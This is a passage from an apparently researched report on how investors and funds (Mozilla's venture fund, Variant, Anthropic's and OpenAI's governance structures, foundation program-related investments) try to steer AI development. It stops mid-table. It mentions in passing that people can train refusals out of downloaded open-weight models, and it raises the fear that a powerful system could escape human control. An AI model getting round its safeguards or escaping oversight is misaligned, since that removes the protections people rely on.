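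Mozilla's strategy also describes the fund as a "radar" for trends, talent and partners that the rest of the organisation can use, so Mozilla might be satisfied even if the fund only returned its $35 million. But Mozilla planned from the start to bring in other investors, and an outside limited partner would get no use from the radar.

### The $1.4 billion plan

In its *State of Mozilla* report, Mozilla writes of "focusing" its reserves, brand and staff on shifting the balance of power in AI. It expects to spend about $650 million in 2026, about 80% of it on core products such as the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program. The other 20%, or $130 million, is for open and trustworthy AI, and must cover start-ups as well as features in Mozilla's own products, developer tools, grants and fellowships. Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'*, which summarises a CNBC story,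 describes a much larger plan, in which Mozilla deploys roughly $1.4 billion in reserves to fund start-ups.

The planned spending is close to the $658.5 million that Mozilla earned from Firefox in 2024, so Mozilla could pay for most of the plan from a normal year's income and leave its reserves largely intact. The venture fund's initial $35 million equals 2.5% of those reserves.

About 85% of Mozilla's revenue depends on search, mostly through payments from Google, one of the companies it hopes to challenge. Its strategy lists this as a weakness, along with a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results. Mozilla wants at least three of its organisations to each earn more than $25 million a year from outside sources by 2028, up from one. Its other targets also concern its own products, community and income, so Mozilla could meet all of them even if the AI industry became more concentrated.

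Katy Knight of the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, doubts that public-interest investors can take on the largest companies directly. "It can't be competition. We will lose," she said on an investors' call. By mid-2026, OpenAI had raised 130 times as much money as Mozilla held in reserve. Mozilla replies that it loosened an earlier monopoly in web browsers by helping an ecosystem grow rather than by dominating the market. But training frontier models year after year, unlike building a competitive browser, costs more than any organisation of Mozilla's size could afford.

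### New Media Ventures and its applicants

New Media Ventures, an American funder of progressive media and civic technology, studied 209 applicants to its 2025 funding round for responsible AI (Salinas, Sanders and colleagues, *2025 Pipeline Insights*). Of these, 65% were nonprofits and 35% were start-ups. Their projects include emergency response systems for deaf people, tools that fill in government forms through conversation, and help for workers whose employers have withheld wages.

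Three-quarters of the start-ups wanted less than $1 million, and in each of the four sectors reported, between 81% and 91% had fallen short of their fundraising goals. Among the nonprofits, 42% had fallen short. People of colour led 65% of the nonprofits with budgets under $500,000, while white leaders ran 56% of those with larger budgets.

New Media Ventures is describing its own applicants, though, and has an interest in persuading donors that those applicants need more money. It offered $50,000, which is little use to a start-up that has already raised millions. Applicants reported their own figures, and the funder checked them only for applicants who reached the interview stage. Salinas and colleagues accept that the offer attracted small organisations, but maintain that the gaps by race and gender are not a result of how they selected applicants. To show this, they would need data on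 founders who didn't apply. Some of the groups are also very small. Among start-ups seeking $1 million to $2.5 million, two of the eight led by men had met their targets and none of the seven led by women had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nearly a quarter of the nonprofit applicants in the study rely on open-source models at the core of their work. Many others use the big providers' cloud models because they are affordable, despite the risk that switching later will be hard. Some projects also have community review boards or data cooperatives. A funder could back many such projects, each answerable to a different community, and still leave most of them dependent on the same few labs.

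### Variant's commercial version

Jesse Walden founded the venture firm Variant in 2020 to invest in crypto. It has a fund six times the size of Mozilla's. Roberts (2026), in *Variant raises $222 million for new fund*, reports that Walden now invests in "autonomy", meaning any application that gives users more agency, including AI agents and financial services that run without a bank's permission.

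Variant's first three funds bet that blockchains, shared records that no single company controls, would let people own more of the online world. Supporters called this future Web3. Roberts writes that it never really arrived, because crypto products were clumsy and the technology giants remained just as dominant. Walden points instead to successes in finance such as Uniswap, a trading platform in Variant's portfolio.

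Crypto offers one way to invest in a network that has no owner. The network can issue tokens, which investors can buy early and sell later, much like shares. This lets a fund profit from a decentralised system without closing it. But tokens often carry votes, and early investors may hold enough of them to control a nominally decentralised network.

A profit-seeking fund can serve plural AI wherever customers will pay for control. A company that wants an agent to work across several suppliers' systems has a reason to avoid being locked into one. Walden expects this to weaken the giants, because agents will go elsewhere if a platform such as Facebook cuts off access to its data. But his definition of autonomy would also cover a helpful agent that runs entirely on a frontier lab's closed model. If the company behind that agent could make more money by trapping its users, the definition would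 give Variant no grounds to object, whereas Mozilla's Manifesto at least gives Mozilla grounds to refuse the investment.

### Is variety safer?

Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, argues that openness can make AI "safe and accountable by design" because anyone can inspect it. This is partly right, since outside researchers can test an open model without its developer's permission, which would help evaluators whose access now depends on the labs. But reading the weights doesn't reveal why a model behaves as it does, and many open developers keep their training data private.

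Variety could also stop one flaw from causing failures everywhere at once. If every hospital in a country uses the same AI system, and that system has a 5% chance of a serious fault each year, there is a 5% chance that all the hospitals have the fault together. If they use five systems with independent faults, the chance that all five fail in the same year is about 3 in 10 million (0.05^5). The chance that at least one fails rises to 23% (1 − 0.95^5), but hospitals are usually better off with more frequent partial failures than with a 5% chance of all failing together.

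The calculation assumes that AI models are independent of one another, but they may have too much in common. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of different sizes, from several developers, all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor about time. They attribute this to similar training data, methods and designs. The result suggests that funding another general chatbot adds little variety, though it doesn't prove that models share security flaws. A system trained on different data for a different task would probably add more variety.

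Having many models makes misuse harder to prevent, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who make them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away without the developer knowing. Closed models are misused too. Ghosh and colleagues describe people using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress strangers in photographs. But xAI can change Grok for every user, which a developer can't do with a model people have already downloaded.

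Surman's best example can support arguments for or against open models. He cites the American government's suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a warning that one country can cut off technology that others rely on. Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic had limited an earlier version to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. If the weights had been public, neither Anthropic nor the government could have restricted the model.

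The danger therefore depends on how capable the open system is. It is a strong reason not to fund open weights with Mythos's hacking ability, but a weak reason to avoid Probabl or a Kinyarwanda banking assistant. A fund that treats all openness as good cannot tell these investments apart.

### Open models without mission funds

Open models have spread quickly with little help from mission-aligned funds. Surman cites a study by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, which found that open models' share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. The share elsewhere may be lower, because OpenRouter's customers like to try different models. A $35 million fund spread over 55 companies can't have caused much of that growth.

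Large companies and conventional investors paid for much of open and plural AI. The Financial Times' *Open source could pop the AI bubble* reports that the French company Mistral released all of its new models openly. Salinas and colleagues list Mistral's funding among four deals that made up nearly half of all venture money in one quarter. Chinese developers also release strong open models. Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, goes further than most by also publishing its training data, but it isn't a venture investment.

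Mozilla's best answer is that big technology companies and Chinese developers could stop releasing open models. Mozilla's strategy lists this as a threat that would make its plan "obsolete / outflanked" if no public models replaced them. People could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall behind. This is a good reason to want a more dependable supply of open models, perhaps from governments, but a poor reason to invest in a small venture fund, which couldn't pay to train the replacements.

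Such a fund can afford to invest in the software and data around a model. Mozilla's open-source report found that changing the software that connects a model to its users and tools can affect performance more than changing the model itself. Commercial investors have noticed this too, so a mission fund will face competition for the best toolmakers. It will face much less competition in funding speech and text data for languages that big developers neglect. For example, a free model from France or China is of limited use to a Rwandan bank until someone has collected enough spoken Kinyarwanda to train it.

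## Can investors make an AI company go slower?

The funds described so far pay for tools that check AI, or for alternatives to the biggest systems. Neither makes the frontier labs slow down. An investor who wants them to slow down can refuse them money, buy shares and try to influence them, or back legal structures that limit what their owners can demand. Any of these might change one company, but the labs are racing one another, and a lab that spends six months on extra tests gives its rivals six months to overtake it.

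### Why one careful lab isn't enough

Suppose five labs are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and each has the same chance of finishing first. All five rush, and a rushed system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the overall risk is 10%. An investor then persuades one lab to test carefully, which cuts the risk from its own system to 2%. If that lab kept its one-in-five chance of finishing first, the overall risk would fall to 8.4% (0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10%). But testing takes time. If the lab's chance of finishing first drops to one in twenty, the investor has spent a lot to lower the overall risk by only 0.4 percentage points, to 9.6%.

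These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that only the first system matters. That assumption is roughly right for the fear that a very powerful system could escape human control, but wrong for everyday harms. A chatbot that stops giving dangerous medical advice helps its users even if every rival is faster.

If all five labs test carefully, the risk falls to 2%, and none of them loses its place because they all slow down together. A lab therefore gives up little by promising to slow down if the others do, and an investor can ask for that promise without asking the lab to fall behind.

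In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) describes the reply from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kaplan agrees that the measure is useful but says it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches skills such as coding. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 scores better than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), although OpenAI built o3 around that later training. Kaplan adds that a lab could make its score look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on this measure alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Investors can encourage an agreement, but they can't settle technical disputes like this one.

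### Refusing to invest

Refusing to fund a lab slows it down only if nobody else supplies the money. By mid-2026, Anthropic had raised about 11,500 times as much venture money as the median new American venture fund had available to invest, so one mission-aligned fund's refusal makes no difference.

A public offering lets a lab raise money from almost anyone. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the combined size of Anthropic's November offering and the private sale alongside it at about $107 billion, excluding some extra shares. Now that the shares are listed, selling them in protest takes no cash away from Anthropic.

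Refusing to invest could matter more at the start, when a lab has few staff and no product. Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that well-known advocates of taking extinction risk seriously led Anthropic's early rounds, instead of the ordinary early-stage investors one would expect. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million Series A in 2021, when the median Series A was $11 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, led a $580 million Series B a year later, when the median was $23 million.

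Tallinn has argued that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, perhaps at a better valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding investors. Anthropic's $450 million Series C in May 2023 partly supports him, since an ordinary venture firm, Spark Capital, led the round, and Google, Salesforce and Zoom took part. But ChatGPT had made AI fashionable by then, so the round is weak evidence that an ordinary firm would have put $124 million into a new lab in 2021.

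Suppose every safety-minded investor had refused to fund Anthropic. If there was an 80% chance that other investors would have stepped in at once, and a 20% chance that Anthropic would have needed another year to find the money, the refusal would have delayed it by 2.4 months on average (0.2 × 12). OpenAI and Google didn't need those investors, so the refusal wouldn't have delayed them.

An investor who refuses to fund a lab also withholds approval of it. At least one person who worried about AI risk turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to endorse its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn thinks the names of safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he isn't sure. If so, a respected investor's refusal could hurt a young lab's recruiting more than its funding.

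### What Tallinn's investment bought

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, and sat on its board. In 2023 he explained his strategy in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." When Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn contacted him immediately, but he had mixed feelings about the investment. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but called it "proliferation" because one more competitor could speed everyone up.

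Tallinn argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries, rather than taking one himself. Tallinn credits Anthropic with holding back its first chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns. But Amodei and his colleagues reportedly left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention, so they might have waited without an investor's prompting.

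A clearer test came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause new research for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic said it doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed", and began to favour government limits on the computing power labs may use for training. A fund with a 1% stake is unlikely to persuade a lab to delay a model if the lead investor in the lab's first large round couldn't persuade it to sign a letter.

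Tallinn has since become more alarmed. He told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people don't keep AI under human control. He wants labs to stop training new models, though they could keep using existing ones. He cited one step in the right direction, according to Dina, and the government took it without shareholders' help: the Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

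Another early investor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing". He now thinks Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down. The couple moved their shares, worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally.

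Anthropic's flotation gives early mission investors a great deal of money but very little control. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the ordinary shares, including those sold to the public, carry the rest. The founders could therefore outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined. Bankman-Fried's FTX, the largest early investor, bought non-voting shares. An investor like Moskovitz can still criticise the company in public, and people may listen because he helped to start it.

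The money may turn out to be the more useful result. Tallinn has said that he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He concedes that this works badly if powerful AI arrives before he can sell, but a flotation makes selling much easier. An ordinary venture firm must pass most of its gains to its limited partners, who can spend them on anything. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports the value of two such firms' holdings after the flotation. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest, firms like these would probably have owned their shares too, and less of the profit would have gone to safety.

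### A safer leader or a faster race?

People who defend the investment in Anthropic argue that someone will lead the race, so it had better be someone careful. Critics reply that Anthropic made the race faster. The five-lab example can include both effects. Suppose a careful sixth lab enters, and the other five hurry even more to stay ahead of it, which raises the risk from a rushed system from 10% to 11%. The careful lab's own system still carries a 2% risk. If p is its chance of finishing first, the overall risk is

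p × 2% + (1 − p) × 11%

The overall risk is below the original 10% only if p, the careful lab's chance of finishing first, is more than one in nine. Anthropic is now one of the leading labs, so its chance would easily exceed that. But competition may also have made the careful lab less careful. If its own risk is 6% and its rivals' risk has risen to 13%, it makes the world safer only if its chance of finishing first is above 43%. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic sped up its rivals or how much safer its own systems are, so investors can reasonably disagree about which case is closer to the truth.

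A lab that is six months ahead of its rivals can spend five months on extra tests and still finish first, an option that a lab already behind doesn't have. There is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to use its time this way. According to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Safety-minded investors hoped to pay for this kind of behaviour, though there is no sign that they asked for it.

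But a lab has to move fast to build a lead, which makes its rivals move faster. It then has to be willing to give up that lead to be cautious when the stakes are highest. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and that he still wasn't sure anyone should be doing this work.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

Investors and founders can also try to constrain a company before it comes under pressure. Weiss calls this "aligned structuring", which means dividing control and profits in a way meant to put the public interest ahead of making money. He doubts that it works well, because profit-seeking investors and partners keep informal power over the company and can profit from it in ways unrelated to their shares. Unusual structures also make it harder to attract money and staff.

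OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with promises of $1 billion in donations. By 2019 it had decided it needed billions more, so it created a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and most of the directors owned no shares in it. OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Press reports put Microsoft's cap at 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019.

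These limits were generous. An investor who makes 100 times her money in ten years earns 58% a year, and even 20 times is 35% a year. Most venture investments return far less than either, so for years the cap gave OpenAI's investors no reason to care less about profit.

Weiss also points out that the cap applied only to returns on shares. Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology, and its earnings from products that used the technology were not capped. Large technology companies often invest so they can earn money from such products or get an early look at new research.

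A cap can even make an investor less patient. Suppose her stake is worth $900 million and her cap is $1 billion. An expensive safety programme has an even chance of raising the stake's value to $2 billion, by winning customers' trust, or lowering it to $600 million. Without a cap, her stake would be worth $1.3 billion on average with the programme, so she supports it. With the cap, she can't receive more than $1 billion, so the average falls to $800 million, less than her stake is worth now, and she opposes the programme. Weiss is right about this, but a rushed launch is also a gamble, so a capped investor has less reason to support that too.

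The best support for Weiss's point about informal power comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. A board with legal control of a company can't do much if the staff and the partner that supplies the computers side with someone else.

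In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace its nonprofit's control with a large shareholding. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and OpenAI revised it in May 2025. The final version, from October 2025, leaves the nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation and lets it appoint the corporation's directors. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value, which suggests that the caps are gone, although OpenAI hasn't published the details.

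OpenAI's investors got the financial terms they wanted, but the nonprofit kept formal control. OpenAI's original structure deserves some credit for that, because its charitable mission and controlling nonprofit gave critics something specific to defend and state officials a reason to get involved.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has never limited its investors' profits. It is a public benefit corporation, and it gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, control over part of its board. Anthropic's description of the trust lists five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to the company's 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, the trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits.

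Anthropic's trust was created in the Series C round in 2023. Weiss explains that it could elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. It also had some protection against changes that would significantly alter the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. One clause let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which weakened the arrangement.

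According to Zinner, who draws on the prospectus, the trust still elects four of Anthropic's seven directors after the flotation. It has had this right since February 2026, though one of the four seats needs additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, of which the founders hold 50.1%. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, so on paper the largest investors have almost no say over who runs Anthropic.

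Anthropic's spending commitments could make it hard for the company to slow down. It has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The flotation and private sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, which would cover the first year but only 13% of the total. If the trust's directors decided to stop training new models for two years, Anthropic could go on selling its existing models, but it would start to lose customers to newer ones while still having to make these payments.

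Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and lenders. Their contracts govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Weiss's argument doesn't require a threat, because directors who care only about the public may still choose speed if they believe the company would otherwise fail and a less careful one would take its place.

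Weiss also worries that good intentions don't make a director competent. A company can release a dangerous model because its managers are greedy or because they have missed the danger. Outsiders may be better at resisting greed, but they know less about the product than its builders. This lack of knowledge is easier to fix than the pressure to pay for computers, because a trust could hire its own technical staff or pay an independent evaluator such as Apollo Research.

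Defenders describe the trust as a backstop. One Anthropic employee has argued that it was never meant to manage the company day to day, that it receives reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release, and that Anthropic consults it on changes to the company's safety policy. Outside shareholders of most companies get less than that. But until the trustees and founders seriously disagree, outsiders can only guess who would prevail.

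### Safe Superintelligence's promise

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later started another lab, Safe Superintelligence. The company promises on its website that its business model will keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Weiss thinks this may mean the company has unusual rules about control or profit, but the promise doesn't mention a trust, a profit cap or an outside director.

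Safe Superintelligence's promise to insulate its work from short-term pressure makes some sense, because a lab with no products has no customers demanding new features. But it still has investors, and Adekoya (2025), a review of four large American venture firms, reports that it raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. If they want a 20% annual return, that $1 billion has to grow to $6.2 billion in ten years, and their funds will eventually have to sell. The promise covers only short-term pressure, and the investors' need to sell grows with time.

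The promise on its website also doesn't protect Sutskever's lab from competitive pressure. If a rival seems close to building superintelligence, Sutskever will have to decide whether to hurry, and an outside investor has no obvious way to hold him to the promise.

### What such structures cost

In a shorter article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss argues that most start-ups can't successfully copy the corporate structures of OpenAI or Anthropic. Founders may put less effort into a company if outsiders can replace them, and limits on employees' gains make it hard to compete for talent. Investors may also avoid an unfamiliar legal form when they could back a simpler company. A few famous start-ups can attract funding and staff despite these drawbacks, but others would lose both, including some that build useful and harmless products.

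Investors seem more willing to accept independent directors than a limit on their returns. Anthropic raised well over $100 billion while a trust could elect much of its board, but OpenAI's investors made a funding round conditional on removing the cap on their returns. Weiss warns that two companies are too few to prove anything.

Apollo Research, a much smaller company, also found more investors than it needed despite having a mission director on its board. Those investors gave up little, though, because the other two directors can outvote the mission director.

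Benefit corporation status alone does very little. Weiss argues that directors of an ordinary American company can already justify safety work as good for the company's long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation, and people still misused its chatbot, Grok.

A fund can get a say over safety through ordinary contract terms. A company's charter or shareholder agreement can give an investor a veto over decisions such as dropping a safety policy or selling to a frontier lab. The best time to negotiate for a veto is in an early round, when the company needs the money and the investor is large enough to have leverage. Mission-aligned funds rarely lead rounds, so they rarely write these terms. Even a perfect veto would slow only that company and not its competitors.

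### What mainstream investors check

Ordinary funds supply most of the money, so modest checks by all of them might do more than strict checks by a few. In the survey of 56 venture investors by Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, nearly three-quarters expected responsible companies to do better financially. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, by Reframe's research lead, Oliver Nixon, shows that most of them do little about it. Only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as "good". 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, compared with 74% for environmental, social and governance issues in general.

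Some of the pressure to improve comes from limited partners. In the United States, where federal rules are patchy, they have started to ask fund managers directly how they handle AI risk. European managers also report strong pressure, but it hasn't grown much lately because regulation reached them earlier. About half of the investors surveyed expect AI risk to come up when they next raise a fund.

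Fund managers don't have much confidence in their firms' own checks, and the limited partners have the same gap in knowledge. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes earlier research with 26 large institutions that invest in venture funds. Three-quarters of them saw significant long-term investment risk in the harm that data and AI can do to others, but only 19% had enough expertise to develop their own approach. They tend to rely on the fund managers' knowledge, but admit that they can't judge it well.

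Better training could fix some of this, but Reframe offers such training, so it has an interest in finding the problem. Limited partners also have the least leverage over the largest venture firms, where it matters most. Those firms have no trouble raising money, so a pension fund that asks one of them awkward questions can easily lose its place to an investor that doesn't.

Even if investors checked AI companies well, they would probably not slow a frontier lab. The investors in the survey like responsible AI because it prevents lawsuits and wins cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. One partner at a large New York firm described the approach as "move slow to move fast". These commercial reasons justify fixing a product that leaks data, but not delaying a model that customers want and that mostly endangers other people.

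### Investors who want more speed

Some of the largest venture firms think slowing AI down would do harm. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has described AI safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame". His firm joined OpenAI leaders in founding Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes restrictive AI laws. According to Adekoya, the firm argues that open AI development lets many people build safeguards together, and that strict rules could stifle this. Other critics suspect that the biggest developers ask for rules to protect their lead.

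These firms have billions of dollars at stake, but their argument should still be judged on its merits. Delay does harm if AI would bring large benefits. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 8 billion). Anyone who takes Tallinn's fears even slightly seriously would therefore favor the delay.

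The trade depends on the delay making people safer. If one lab stops and its rivals carry on, the risk may barely fall, and it could rise if the lab that stopped was the most careful. The public wouldn't lose much of the benefit either, since the rivals would supply it. Investors who favour speed therefore have a good argument against asking a single company to pause, but a much weaker one against a limit that binds every lab. Leading the Future's campaigns could help to prevent that kind of limit.

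## Which fund structures allow longer horizons and lower returns?

A fund that has to sell its shares by year ten can't credibly ask a company to take its time. The fund's contract with its limited partners sets both that deadline and the aim of earning a market return, and a fund can change either one without the other. For example, a wealthy family might wait twenty years for a market return. A donor who expects powerful AI soon might accept a loss but want the work done quickly.

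| Design | Who supplies the money | What they may get back | When it must sell | Who can change the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived fund | Limited partners | A profit, but later | After 15 to 20 years | The partners, by agreement |
| Evergreen fund | Investors or a donor | Little until they leave, because the fund reinvests | Never | The fund's owners or board |
| Foundation's charitable investment | One foundation | Any amount, if profit isn't a significant aim | Never | The foundation's trustees, within charity law |
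| Royalty agreement | A charity | A share of sales | Never | The charity for its own money, the company for its product |
| Nonprofit beside a fund | Donors and limited partners | Donors nothing, partners a profit | At the end of the fund's term | The nonprofit's board and the fund's manager |

### Funds with longer lives

Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate fund that Bill Gates and other wealthy investors started in 2016, is planned to last twenty years. The Engine, which MIT started the same year for companies that turn difficult science into products, also has a planned term longer than the usual ten years. Both invest in technologies such as fusion power, which can take a decade to build before anyone knows whether they will sell. Neither fund has reached the end of its term, so their final results are not yet known.

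A longer fund life gives slow companies time to grow, but it doesn't lower the return investors want. An investor who wants 10% a year for twenty years needs to get back 6.7 times the original investment. The manager also collects fees for longer. A $50 million fund that charged 2% a year for all twenty years would pay its manager $20 million, leaving $30 million to invest. Its companies would have to return 1.67 times the amount invested in them to pay back the investors' $50 million.

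In a fund with a longer horizon, the manager receives her share of the profit later, so she depends more on the yearly fee, which she collects for as long as the fund stays open. This gives her less reason to sell a company that has stopped improving. Limited partners can restore some of the pressure to sell by cutting the fee after year ten, or by voting then on whether the fund should continue.

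A longer fund life helps with some AI goals more than others. A fund that aims to prevent a disaster within the next few years, as Tallinn does, gains little from being able to hold shares until 2046. But a long-lived fund that owns part of an independent auditor doesn't have to push the auditor to sell itself to a frontier lab in year ten.

An evergreen fund goes further and has no end date. It puts the proceeds of each sale into new investments. Suppose a donor gives such a fund $50 million, and each round of investments takes eight years and returns 90% of what went in. The fund invests $50 million, then $45 million, then $40.5 million, and so on. The total it can eventually invest is

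$50 million / (1 − 0.9) = $500 million

although only $135.5 million of that goes out in the first three rounds, the last of which starts in year 16. If running costs take another 16% of each round (2% a year), only 74% comes back and the total falls to $192 million. That is still almost four times what the donor could have given in grants, so a fund that steadily loses money can do more good than a grant programme if its companies are about as useful per dollar as the grantees.

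The risk of a fund with no end date is that nobody ever has to admit failure. American Research and Development had no end date, and it was slow to drop its weak companies.

### Charitable investments by foundations

American private foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year to keep their tax advantages, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Issues Rules Favorable to Foundations on Program-Related Investments* explains. A program-related investment, which a foundation makes for a charitable purpose, counts towards that 5%. A foundation with $1 billion must pay out $50 million, so if it puts $10 million into program-related investments, it needs to give only $40 million in grants. According to Steptoe's *Exempt Organizations Advisory*, the foundation can also exclude the investment from its assets when it calculates the 5%.

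The IRS, the American tax authority, sets three conditions for a foundation's investment to count as program-related. Its main purpose must be charitable, profit must not be a significant purpose, and the foundation must not be trying to influence laws or elections. One useful test of the profit condition is whether people who invest only for profit would accept the same terms. A high return doesn't disqualify the investment, and the IRS judges it on what the foundation knew at the time. Program-related investments are exempt from the 10% tax a foundation owes on money it invests so carelessly that it endangers its charitable work.

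The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* gives examples of what qualifies as a program-related investment. Buying $100,000 of ordinary shares and spending the dividends on charity doesn't qualify, because owning the shares serves no charitable purpose. A foundation's investment does qualify if it buys shares in a drug company that would not otherwise develop a vaccine for a disease of the poor. In return, the company must publish its research and sell the vaccine at a price poor people can afford, though it may charge others the market price. In another example, a recycling business has found some commercial investors but not enough, and a foundation may buy shares on the same terms as those investors.

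By this test, a foundation would struggle to justify buying into Goodfire's Series B, since ordinary investors were eager to pay the same price. A company with few customers that checks whether models can help build biological weapons is a much better candidate. However, Nonprofit Law Blog's *Program-Related Investments* notes that the permitted purposes leave out "testing for public safety", which is otherwise a recognised charitable purpose. A foundation that backs an AI evaluator would therefore have to rely on another purpose, such as scientific research in the public interest, and could ask the company to publish its results, as in the vaccine example.

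For a foundation, investing through a venture fund is harder than buying a company's shares, because most venture funds are partnerships. The Treasury explained in its final rules (Federal Register, 2016) that tax law attributes a partnership's activities to the foundation that invests in it. The foundation then has to show that those activities don't endanger its charitable status. The Treasury declined to add an example of such an investment because the answer depends on too many details. Large foundations still invest this way. The Gates Foundation, for example, held $114.5 million of program-related investments in funds at the end of 2025.

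The Gates Foundation has the most informative record. It made its first program-related investment in 2009. About seven years later, ImpactAlpha reported in a study that the foundation expected to lose roughly 10% of the money across nearly 50 investments. The foundation had lost its entire investment in one biotechnology company and made 17 times its money on another. The foundation sponsored the study and chose which investments to include.

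The Gates Foundation's accounts now look worse. According to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, the shares and fund stakes it held at the end of 2025 had cost $762 million, and it valued them at $484 million, 37% less. Its program-related investments as a whole lost $70 million in 2023 (according to the previous year's statements), $154 million in 2024 and $138 million in 2025. The 37% excludes investments the foundation has already sold, so it isn't the return on the whole programme. Many of these companies work on vaccines and treatments for people who can't pay much, and if the foundation had given the $762 million as grants, it would have had no assets left from it. Still, a $50 million evergreen fund that lost 37% each time it invested its money could invest only $135 million in total, before running costs.

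According to the Gates Foundation's *FAQ*, its investment team sells an investment once it has met its charitable aim, rather than by the usual deadline, as long as the sale won't undo the benefit. The proceeds go into new grants and investments. This works for an aim such as getting a vaccine approved. It works less well for AI security, which Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, compares to a company's cybersecurity, which is never finished. An AI fund would need narrower aims, such as having three independent companies offer a particular test at a price small developers can afford.

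A company that takes this money also depends on one donor's priorities. Bill Gates is the foundation's only trustee, and he and the trust that holds its endowment contributed $8.8 billion in 2025. Few other foundations could step in, because most don't make such investments. Negrón and Resner write in *Why impact investing needs to prioritize public interest technology* (2023) that most philanthropies haven't built the capacity to find and judge technology companies.

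### Taking the first losses

A foundation can also use its money to attract other investors. Convergence, which studies investments that mix charitable and commercial money, notes that foundations can give grants, invest on ordinary commercial terms, or make loans and equity investments on generous terms, such as taking the first losses.

Suppose a foundation puts $10 million into a $50 million fund and pension funds put in the other $40 million. On equal terms, the foundation would get a fifth of every payout. If it takes the first losses, the pension funds get their $40 million back before the foundation gets its $10 million. They split any profit in proportion to what they put in. The table shows three equally likely outcomes, in millions of dollars after fees.

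| Fund pays out | Equal terms: pension funds | Equal terms: foundation | First losses: pension funds | First losses: foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
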